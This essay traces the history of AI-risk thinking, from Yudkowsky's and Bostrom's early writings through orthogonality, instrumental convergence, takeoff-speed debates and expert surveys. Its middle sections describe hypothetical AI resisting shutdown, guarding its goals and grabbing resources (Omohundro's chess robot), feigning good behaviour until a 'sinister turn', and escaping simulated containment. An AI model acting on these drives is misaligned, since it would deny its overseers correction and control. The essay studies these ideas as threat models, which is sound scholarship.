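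The exchange also suggests that Bostrom had both transhumanist hopes and worries about superintelligence from early on, rather than changing his mind between joining the transhumanists and becoming famous for his warnings. In 1998, the year he helped found the World Transhumanist Association, he wrote of people's "gradual metamorphoses into posthumans" as something to protect, and in the same message he said he hoped to write a paper over Christmas on how to control a superintelligence.

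Yudkowsky shifted his position slightly within weeks. In February 1999 he told the list that he did not intend to let "selfish, badly programmed" machines wipe out humanity, because humans might have moral value and deserve to be preserved. This is very close to Bostrom's insurance argument, though Yudkowsky may have thought of it himself. In March he added that he would oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, and that anything wise enough to do that safely should be able to do it without his consent.

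### An institute to outrun nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had meanwhile found a second reason to develop AI quickly. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled an argument in 1997 or 1998 about whether people could defend themselves against molecular machines. When other technophiles spoke of unassailable diamond walls, he replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and he noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth was at risk. He decided to develop AI before nanotechnology, as he had been "originally planning to do", "but now, with a different reason", and he became no more cautious about AI itself.

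Yudkowsky turned this into a programme in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he revised over the following months. The first step was a "seed AI", less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself, then use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again. He wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set these deadlines in order to finish before nanotechnology was developed, and didn't claim they were the most likely dates. He defined success as at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe.

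The plan relied on a new industry to get there. Volunteers would develop the basic design in the open, as they had with the Linux operating system, and companies would pay for it because it made programming cheaper. He expected many people to react badly if they heard what the project was for. Ideally, politicians would not interfere, there would be no television programmes about the singularity, and people afraid of technology would worry about something else. He wanted supporters to oppose regulation of AI, or evade it if it passed, and mentioned moving the work to Australia or China.

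The plan also called for a non-profit institute. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. In the same year he published his *Singularitarian Principles*, which used "Singularitarian" to mean somebody who worked to bring about the singularity, where the word had earlier meant somebody who merely believed in it. The institute soon dropped the industry and the volunteers, because Yudkowsky now thought a small private team might build the seed AI by itself.

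He made the same kind of argument as Good had in 1965, with nanotechnology in place of nuclear war. No such nanotechnology had arrived by 2010, or by late 2026, and if the deadline was wrong, much of the reason for hurrying was wrong too.

### Joy reads the same books

Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000, three months before the institute opened. Joy was outside the movement and had no ties to the Extropians, but he took much of his evidence from inside it. He wrote that his unease dated from a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, after which Kurzweil gave him an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He had also read Moravec and Drexler.

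Nuclear weapons need rare materials and the resources of a state, but Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would mostly need knowledge, which small groups or even individuals could acquire. Their products might also copy themselves, so one machine could become billions. If millions of people could each start such a disaster, one person would be enough to cause it. Joy therefore wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, a policy he called relinquishment.

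Joy also disagreed with Kurzweil about what would count as a good outcome. He doubted that the result of Kurzweil's proposed merger of humans and machines would still be human, so he regarded the merger itself as a loss.

His essay reached people who had never heard of the Extropians, the kind of publicity Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid. The essay did not persuade the Singularity Institute. The contents list of the institute's main 2001 publication has a minus sign beside the policies "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" and a plus sign beside "Selective Support".

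### Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a work of nearly book length, appeared in June 2001. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond the human level. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since such methods would fail as it improved. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

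The benefits of success and the harm from failure could both be arbitrarily large. He now thought the outcome depended on how people designed the machine's goals, although in December 1998 he had thought it foolish to try to control those goals. He did not ask anyone to slow down.

Yudkowsky was still rather confident. He considered a sceptic's example in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it kills everyone by turning the whole solar system into a computer. He answered that the story is frightening only because every listener knows that this would be unfriendly, and that if designers could build an AI that fully understood what the listeners understand, they might not need to compromise. This is close to what Bostrom had told him in 1998 about a superintelligence understanding our moral terms, and it has the same weakness, which is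 that an AI might understand exactly why people would object and still carry on.

Goertzel called Yudkowsky's book the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, and Drexler said it had begun to fill one of the greatest blanks in the picture of humanity's future. So by 2001 some of the movement's best-known technologists accepted that a superintelligence could be hostile, or at least thought the question important. They could praise the book without giving up their hopes because Yudkowsky offered a way to fulfil them.

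### How Yudkowsky remembered it

Yudkowsky's posts of 2008 give a more dramatic account. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that his doubts began in 2000 with the small question of whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them, even if life were meaningless. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably prefer to live. To be fair to him, Yudkowsky began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality in case it found none by pure logic. He thought this was a minor repair, but it made him think for the first time about morality as something a programmer must specify in detail. The more he worked on it, the less he could believe that the machine would supply morality for itself.

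Yudkowsky didn't give up his plans at once. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that in 2001 he shifted his beliefs gradually, never said that he had been wrong, and found new justifications for the same plan. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), in late 2002 he finally looked back at his 1997 proposal and saw what it would have done. He compared it to building a gun, loading it and putting it to his own head. He concluded that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready", which he found very hard in a field where people earned respect by being ready to write code.

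Much of this agrees with the documents. The 1998 posts contain the argument about meaning, and *The Plan to Singularity* confirms that fear of nanotechnology gave Yudkowsky a new reason for an old plan. A commenter under the 2008 post also quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement. Four years earlier, he had told den Otter that enhancement was too slow and that he trusted humans less than AIs. The 2002 message is good evidence that he had changed his mind about something by then, though he added that nobody would fund such work and that computers were still getting faster.

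The beginning of Yudkowsky's story is less reliable. The small question of 2000 is almost the same as a point Bostrom had put to him in December 1998, that people want to survive whether or not morality requires it. *That Tiny Note of Discord* presents the question as a thought that occurred to him unprompted. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalled that "someone" had asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, but he gave no name or date. He also described the person he was in 2000 as much the same as in 1997, although in posts from early 1999 he promised to oppose badly programmed machines.

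None of this suggests that Yudkowsky was dishonest. He warned his readers that memory is reconstructed each time it is recalled, and asked them not to make him read his old writings because it was "too much pain". But he meant the posts as lessons in clear thinking, and a story in which one person notices a flaw and works through its consequences suits that purpose better than one in which a colleague had explained the flaw two years earlier. Accounts differ even on the date of the final realisation, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts in 2003.

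In 1998, Yudkowsky wrote about human extinction and accepted it as a possible result of creating something greater. By 2002, he no longer believed that whatever replaced humanity would be better, so he saw extinction as a disaster. The 2008 posts also make this change look like the discovery of a danger, although he already knew of the danger in 1998.

### Bostrom's definition of disaster

Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks" came out in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had founded. He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25 per cent.

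Bostrom's list of ways humanity could end suddenly begins with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, followed by nuclear war, and includes a badly programmed superintelligence a little further down. His example of such a superintelligence is nearly the same as the Riemann story that Yudkowsky had tried to defuse nine months earlier, but he presented it as a straightforward warning.

The second half of the definition reflects the movement's hopes. If humanity survived comfortably for a million years but never became posthuman, Bostrom would count that as an existential disaster, because people would have lost most of what they could have become. He listed a permanent halt to technological progress among the possible causes. By this definition, complete and permanent relinquishment would be a catastrophe, whereas Joy would have called it a success.

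Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones. A year later he suggested that superintelligence might be one of the protective ones, since a friendly superintelligence could deal with nanotechnology. So the best-known early paper on existential risk was a transhumanist's warning that the future he hoped for might not arrive. People who later used the term "existential risk" often left out that hope, and many use it to mean simply extinction. A reader who knows only that meaning could easily take Bostrom for an opponent of the movement he was writing for.

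### Who kept the word

The Singularity Institute's stated purpose changed in stages from building advanced AI to mainly preventing harm from it. On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, the institute stated that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of AI safety*. The wording changed in 2007. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim by about 2010 as "to reduce the risk of a catastrophe".

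The Singularity Institute also ran the largest public meetings on the subject. The speakers at the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University in 2006, included Kurzweil, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted limits on the technologies under discussion. The audience could hear the promise and the warning on the same day, from people who mostly knew each other. The meetings brought the institute money and publicity while its own message was becoming gloomier.

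Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis set up a separate organisation, Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California. It taught future leaders how to deal with accelerating change, while the Singularity Institute studied the intelligence explosion, so two of the meanings of "singularity" now each had an institution. The similar names could confuse people. An executive who had taken the university's course on cheaper solar panels and faster gene sequencing might not have understood why the institute was worried about the end of the world.

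The disagreement also divided former allies. In 2010 Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* and later worked with the institute, criticized what he called its "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who built advanced AI without a proven method of making it friendly would very probably end the human race. He accepted that this could happen but had seen no good argument that it was likely. In 2012 the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky questioned the institute's arguments and competence in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and agreed with much of it, especially about the institute's past. Karnofsky was judging the institute as a charity that claimed to reduce a risk, which would have made little sense in 2000.

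In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University. Yudkowsky later explained on his website that the word had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that his work had little to do with the steady improvement of computer chips. He told readers to forget the word and returned to Good's term, "intelligence explosion". The timeline dates the start of AI safety's separation from transhumanism to 2013. The new name marked a public break, but the institute's aims had already been changing for twelve years, and Yudkowsky remained its best-known thinker.

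The new vocabulary also appears in later editions of older documents. In the book edition of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky encounters "the concept of intelligence explosion" in 1996, and Atkins is paying for "MIRI" in 2000, thirteen years before the organization took that name. The blog version of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* still has "the Singularity". A historian who used the book to date when these people stopped saying "singularity" would be at least five years too early.

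## The formal arguments for danger, and the replies

In their exchange of December 1998, Bostrom pointed out that a machine could know what is good without wanting it, and Yudkowsky pointed out that a small mistake in its values might grow. Neither point shows that such a machine would hurt anybody, since a superintelligence with peculiar goals might be harmless. In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom gave an example of how such goals could be dangerous. A superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, without any ill will toward people.

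The story depends on the claims that a very intelligent machine could have a silly goal and that pursuing it would bring the machine into conflict with us. By 2014 both claims had names, and people had argued for them at length.

### Clever machines with silly goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the claim about silly goals the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple machine may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wants to be stupid may soon lose its intelligence.

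Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. People who find it absurd that a superintelligence would spend eternity making paperclips usually have something closer to wisdom in mind. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and a machine with equally strange preferences could be very powerful.

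This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative, because "intelligence" now means roughly the ability to plan for any goal. The remaining dispute is whether the machines people actually build will be intelligent only in this narrow sense. Chalmers traced the disagreement to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume, who held that a perfectly rational being could have any values, and Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also be "a morality explosion". Yudkowsky had based his plans on a similar belief in 1997. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain.

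Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. This answers the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it doesn't establish how common such agents would be. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a blog commentary on Bostrom's book, finds a similarly limited claim there, since Bostrom seems to suppose only that somebody *could* program a machine with final goals that stay fixed and override everything else.

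Bostrom separately thought that a machine that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That claim looks weaker now than the thesis itself, because the most capable systems of 2026 learned from a vast amount of human writing and discuss human values fluently. It is still unclear whether they would act on those values when it mattered. Bostrom raised this question in 1998, and arguments about which minds are possible cannot answer it.

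### The chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already explained how a silly goal could become dangerous. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued against the natural assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. When he presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008 he had only ten minutes, so he used the example of a robot that wants to play chess. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), predicts the robot's behaviour roughly as follows:

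1. A better program would play better chess for ever after, so the robot has a reason to improve itself.
2. A careless change might alter what it wants, and a robot that stopped caring about chess would play very little. It therefore studies itself closely and guards its goal.
3. A robot plays no chess once somebody has switched it off, so it resists being switched off.
4. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it tries to get more of them, if necessary by stealing.

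The robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", although nobody had programmed it to be hostile.

Omohundro also used a theorem from economics to argue that a self-improving machine would make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. Competitors exploit only the inconsistencies they find, but a machine that can inspect its own program could look for all of its own in advance. Bostrom thought the pressure to be consistent was weaker than this, at least for beliefs. A machine that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistent beliefs may lose little by keeping them, and it saves the effort of fixing them.

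Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word "drives". He remarked that people with very different aims fill out tax returns because it avoids trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal might be dangerous. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them, count them repeatedly, and keep acquiring equipment for more reliable checks, provided it had no more important goal.

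*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. More computing power would improve its chess without giving it any reason to consider being unplugged. That is right about chess programs, but Omohundro had defined his subject as systems that choose actions in the world, and their options include actions that affect whether they are unplugged. An AI agent that runs commands on a company's servers, for example, chooses among actions that include copying files and changing passwords. The objection does show that convergence requires a machine with some model of the world and of its own place in it.

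Both men listed exceptions. A machine might deliberately adopt a taste for revenge, even when revenge harms it, so that others would believe its threats. A machine with access to good advice may not need to become cleverer. Bostrom mentioned the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, settles there for good, and digests part of its own brain. A machine among equally strong rivals may find that expanding takes too many resources.

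The thesis also leaves open how strong these reasons are. Almost anybody could use more money, whatever their aims, but few people rob banks, because they care about other things and expect to be caught. A machine that had only one goal, and that nobody could catch, would have neither reason to hold back. How dangerous a particular machine is therefore depends on its other goals and how powerful it is, which the thesis does not specify.

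### From two theses to a warning

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined the two theses with the intelligence explosion. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody builds a machine that pursues goals and is far more capable than people.
2. Its intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.
3. Its makers fail to give it goals that would leave people safe.
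4. The goals it has give it reasons to survive, to resist correction and to take resources that people need.
5. It gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it.
6. People therefore lose control of the future, and probably their lives.

The premises about intelligence and about reasons to survive come from the two theses, and philosophers can defend them by argument alone. The other premises are forecasts: that somebody will build the machine, that its makers will fail, and that it will get too far ahead to stop. More reasoning about possible minds won't settle how likely these are, so two people who accept both theses can still disagree widely about the danger. Someone who gives each forecast a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones come true, arrives at a 73 per cent chance of disaster, while someone who gives each a 20 per cent chance arrives at less than 1 per cent.

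Goertzel (2015) made much the same complaint in *Superintelligence*, a review article that shares its main title with Bostrom's book. He agreed that human-level AI would probably lead to something far beyond it within years, and he was trying to build such AI himself. He thought nearly all of Bostrom's core ideas had appeared earlier or at the same time in Yudkowsky's writings. But he objected that both men gave formal arguments that disaster was possible, then often talked as if they had shown it to be likely. He is right about the logic, and the objection applies to a good deal of later writing too.

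Goertzel also objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated every intelligent system as a maximiser of reward, like a machine that earns points for making paperclips and will do anything to get more points. He contrasted this with the "open-ended intelligence" described by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which a mind keeps reorganising itself and outgrowing its earlier form as it develops with its surroundings. He thought the dangers seemed smaller on this view. That is not very reassuring, because a mind that outgrows its aims might outgrow its concern for people as easily as its interest in paperclips. Goertzel had shown that a better outcome was possible, but by his own standard that doesn't make it likely.

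The forecasts need to be checked by measurement, but the theory implies that measuring is hard. A machine too weak to resist its makers has a reason to behave well whatever its goals, since they may switch off or alter one that misbehaves. Bostrom warned that a machine might cooperate while this served its goal, and that in a different situation its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". If so, years of good conduct are only weak evidence of good goals. But anyone who takes bad behaviour as confirmation and dismisses good behaviour will never find the theory wrong. A fair test would need a way to inspect a machine's goals directly, or situations that it can't recognise as tests.

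### Why speed became a danger

When Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to be moral, a fast takeoff was good news because help would arrive sooner. Under orthogonality, good goals are no longer guaranteed, and under convergence, a machine with bad goals has a reason to resist repair. Suppose engineers need six months to notice and correct a fault in a machine's goals. If its abilities double every year, it will be about 1.4 times as capable by then, compared with about 67 million times if they double every week.

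An AI's capabilities can grow in the same way whether the outcome is good or bad. Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that whether an AI's rise to great power is good or bad depends strictly on its goals, so a hard takeoff is "not necessarily a bad thing, nor inevitably a good one". If designers had already solved the problem of giving an AI good goals, a fast takeoff might even be safer than a slow one, because careless competitors would have no time to catch up.

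According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a later debate, a slow takeoff would leave time to test weaker systems and involve governments. A drawback is that the outcome would also depend on the usual political and economic competition, with nobody really in control. The speed of takeoff matters most to people who think the first attempt will probably be wrong.

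### What might stop the explosion

Four years before Bostrom's book, Chalmers tried to make the case for the explosion itself rigorous. To get from human-level AI to something better, he argued that people will probably reach the human level by a method they can extend, such as a learning program with room for improvement. He gave biological reproduction as an example of a method that can't be extended this way, since it reliably creates human-level intelligence but doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children.

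Besides shrinking gains, Chalmers considered the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit not far above ours, though he saw little reason to expect one. He also noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but he expected the energy supply to last for many generations of machines.

He thought the likeliest defeater was a lack of motive, including on the part of the machines, which might be intelligent enough to realise that creating successors was against their interests. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that makes a superintelligence frightening, also suggests why a machine might refuse to build a successor. A machine that wants to preserve its goals has to worry that a cleverer successor won't share them, which is the same problem its human makers face.

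Chalmers suggested using such motives deliberately. Designers could give the first machines a strong aversion to creating others, then study each generation before allowing another. He also recommended keeping early AIs in simulated worlds. But he admitted that no simulation could be leakproof, since observing it lets information out, and a superintelligence could work out what to show its observers. He concluded that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". Simulation might still help with weaker machines.

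A critic who heard Chalmers lecture complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that he refused to define human-level AI or its successors. Chalmers's article does define them, though only by comparison with people and mice. In 2012 he replied to 26 commentaries. By his rough count, four endorsed the claim that an explosion is likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it wholeheartedly. Only three of those seven had dealt with his premises in detail. One, Drew McDermott, pointed out that ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum size for each improvement. That answers the logical objection, but it remains unclear whether real machines would achieve that minimum.

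Walsh, an AI researcher, developed this kind of doubt further. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gave six reasons why machine intelligence might not run away:

- Speed is not intelligence. Vinge's fast-thinking dog still wouldn't play chess.
- Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, and there is no particular reason to expect a tipping point there.
- Skill at a task is different from skill at improving one's own ability to do it.
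- Returns may diminish, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains.
- Intelligence may have limits, physical or otherwise.
- Some problems defeat any ordinary computer, however fast.

Not all of these are reassuring. A machine could be dangerous without solving every problem, because it would only need to outdo the people who might stop it. Walsh also admitted that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to a limit. He considered the point about self-improvement one of the strongest. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had become good at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself, and people had made every advance in the algorithms. That was true in 2016. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which has narrowed the gap between performing a task well and improving the learning method, though these are still different skills.

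Walsh expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years. He doubted only a runaway increase in intelligence, so his objections do not affect most of Bostrom's argument. A machine that people had improved to a superhuman level slowly and with difficulty could still have bad goals and reasons to resist correction, though people would have more time to discover them.

### One project against the world

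The economist Robin Hanson argued against the forecast that a single machine would get too far ahead to stop. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the argument the two had on a blog in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for an extremely rapid takeoff.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks an investor for millions. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

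Hanson thought the nearest real case to UberTool was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

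Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. A computer mouse may make an engineer more productive, but it doesn't improve the engineer's brain. In his 2013 paper he argued that people had made all the gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He thought human history was a poor guide to an AI's growth because an AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements.

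In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky defended the motion that those who move first in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. He tended to imagine a small team creating "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. He pointed out that AI projects of the time wrote most of their own code and borrowed little from one another, much as species don't exchange genes.

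Hanson replied that the advantage of going first had shrunk over the course of history. Early humans displaced their rivals almost entirely, but the first farmers accounted for only about half the spread of farming, because their neighbours copied them and intermarried with them. Edinburgh's early start in the Industrial Revolution did not lead to it taking over the world. Hanson attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily. But he had only three cases, and the machines in dispute would differ from all of them.

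Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than the debate format suggests. Hanson told the audience that "there is a chance he's right" and that somebody should be working on the problem. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* quotes Hanson as saying he "won" the audience vote, though he added that this probably meant little because contrarians usually win such debates.

The AI industry has since come to look more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's picture of a project in a basement. Several large companies build the leading systems from similar designs and chips, and they depend on suppliers around the world. But people did the research for most of that time, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when machines do it. The record so far therefore counts more against his picture of how AI development would start than against his forecast of how it would end.

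### Returns on thinking

In 2013 Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a question about returns on investment. If a machine uses its thinking to improve how it thinks, how much better does it get, and how much more can it gain by using that improved thinking to improve itself again?

Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, this time using the first reactor, which physicists built from uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. When Enrico Fermi let the reaction run, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew so slowly only because a few of the neutrons arrived late. Yudkowsky wrote that with the same k and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every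 tenth of a second. Fermi was safe because he understood this beforehand, but nobody has comparable knowledge of minds.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

- With k well below 1, the easy discoveries run out. People could build a machine as clever as von Neumann, but it wouldn't be worth the cost.
- With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole economy without any one project pulling ahead. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy might double every month to every year.
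- With k far above 1 and short delays, one AI improves itself rapidly, solves the problem of predicting protein structures, and orders custom proteins by email to build molecular machinery.

Events have already differed from the details of the last story. In 2020, AlphaFold, a specialised program that doesn't improve itself, largely solved protein structure prediction, so that advance didn't require runaway self-improvement.

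Economists and forecasters now often use r, which is easier to estimate than k. It is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all research effort to date. If quality doubled three times while cumulative effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

Now suppose that AI does the research, so that the effort supplied each year grows in proportion to the quality of the software. For quality to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. But the researchers are now twice as productive. Dividing by two, each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before it:

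| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 25 years |
| 1 | 1 (constant) | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing, whereas a nuclear reaction with k below 1 stops. When r is above 1, each step is faster than the last. The formula then reaches infinity at a finite date, as Solomonoff's did, but real software would meet some limit first.

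The formula can also be used to check an argument from the 2008 debate. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argued that a self-improving AI should either peter out or explode, and that it was unlikely to have exactly the returns needed to pass through the "soft takeoff keyhole". A reader objected that the growth rate could take any value and that there was no special keyhole. The arithmetic mostly supports the reader, because a fairly wide range of returns produces a soft takeoff. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take between 5 and 54 years for any r between about 0.7 and 1.35.

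In 2025 Forethought put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the central figure, each doubling would take about 11 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling took a year, ten would take a little over six years at the central figure, two and a half years at the top of the range, and about 18,000 years at the bottom. The central estimate slightly favours acceleration, but the range is compatible with nearly every position in the debate.

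The speed of an explosion would depend as much on the length of the first doubling as on r. Hanson guessed in 2008 that an AI going from unimportance to world domination in a week would need about sixty doublings. With r at 2, the first doubling would have to take only about two days.

The calculation also leaves out the experiments AI researchers need to test their ideas, which require computing power. If a project spent 60 per cent of its time on thinking and programming and 40 per cent waiting for experiments to finish, AI that made the thinking and programming instantaneous would make the project only two and a half times as fast. More researchers wouldn't help if they all had to queue for the same computers. People who expect a software explosion reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that cleverer researchers would learn more from fewer or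 smaller experiments. This reply is weaker if some methods can be shown to work only at the largest scale, where each experiment uses much of a laboratory's hardware.

The effects of research effort and computing power are hard to separate in the historical record because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have risen together for years. Some of the progress attributed to research effort in an estimate of r may therefore be due to greater computing power.

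## What surveys and press studies show about hopes and fears

Good, Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about the intelligence explosion because it mattered to them, so their changes of mind are a poor guide to anyone else's. Most people who work on AI have never published anything about it. Since 1972, pollsters have occasionally asked some of them what they expect, and other researchers have counted the hopes and fears expressed in newspapers. If general opinion swung from warning to promise and back to warning, these records should show it.

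### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

The British AI researcher Donald Michie had worked with Turing and Good at Bletchley Park. His 1973 paper, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that success in AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. A good number probably saw both the benefit and the risk.

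Most respondents thought human-level machines were more than twenty years away. In a study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that 27 per cent expected them within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent later than that.

It is unclear whether Michie ran the poll, according to *Michie Survey* by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project on the future of AI. He didn't report how many people answered the takeover question or what "takeover" meant. On the same page as the poll, he described a June 1972 meeting at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, where participants worried that city dwellers would come to depend on computer networks that nobody could fully understand or control. These networks would run telephones, banks, police and hospitals. Some who answered "substantial" may have had this kind of danger in mind rather than Good's machine.

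*Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of that meeting, argues that the ten men who attended were disingenuous when they said 1972 was too early to speculate about the effects of their work. They feared for their funding, among other things. If so, the public silence of AI researchers is weak evidence that they weren't worried.

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey about the date of human-level AI until 2005. The gap includes the years of Vinge's essays, the Extropians and Kurzweil's first bestseller, so we can't tell from surveys whether ordinary AI researchers shared the hopes of the 1990s. One clue comes from 2006, the year of the first Singularity Summit, when the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth College had the audience vote electronically. Müller and Bostrom (2016) published some of the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.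 Of 123 people, 41 per cent thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought machines would never do it. Most of this audience seems to have been neither hopeful nor afraid, because they didn't expect such a machine in their lifetimes.

### Who answered Müller and Bostrom

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, because terms such as "singularity" might put people off. The median estimates were an even chance of such a machine by 2040, a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years after that, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty years.

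Respondents then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave 52 per cent to the two good outcomes and 31 per cent to the two bad ones. Müller and Bostrom summarised this as a chance of about one in three that superintelligence would turn out badly. The groups differed a good deal:

| Group | Replies | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Catastrophe alone |
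|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 41% | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 53% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 61% | 19% | 6% |
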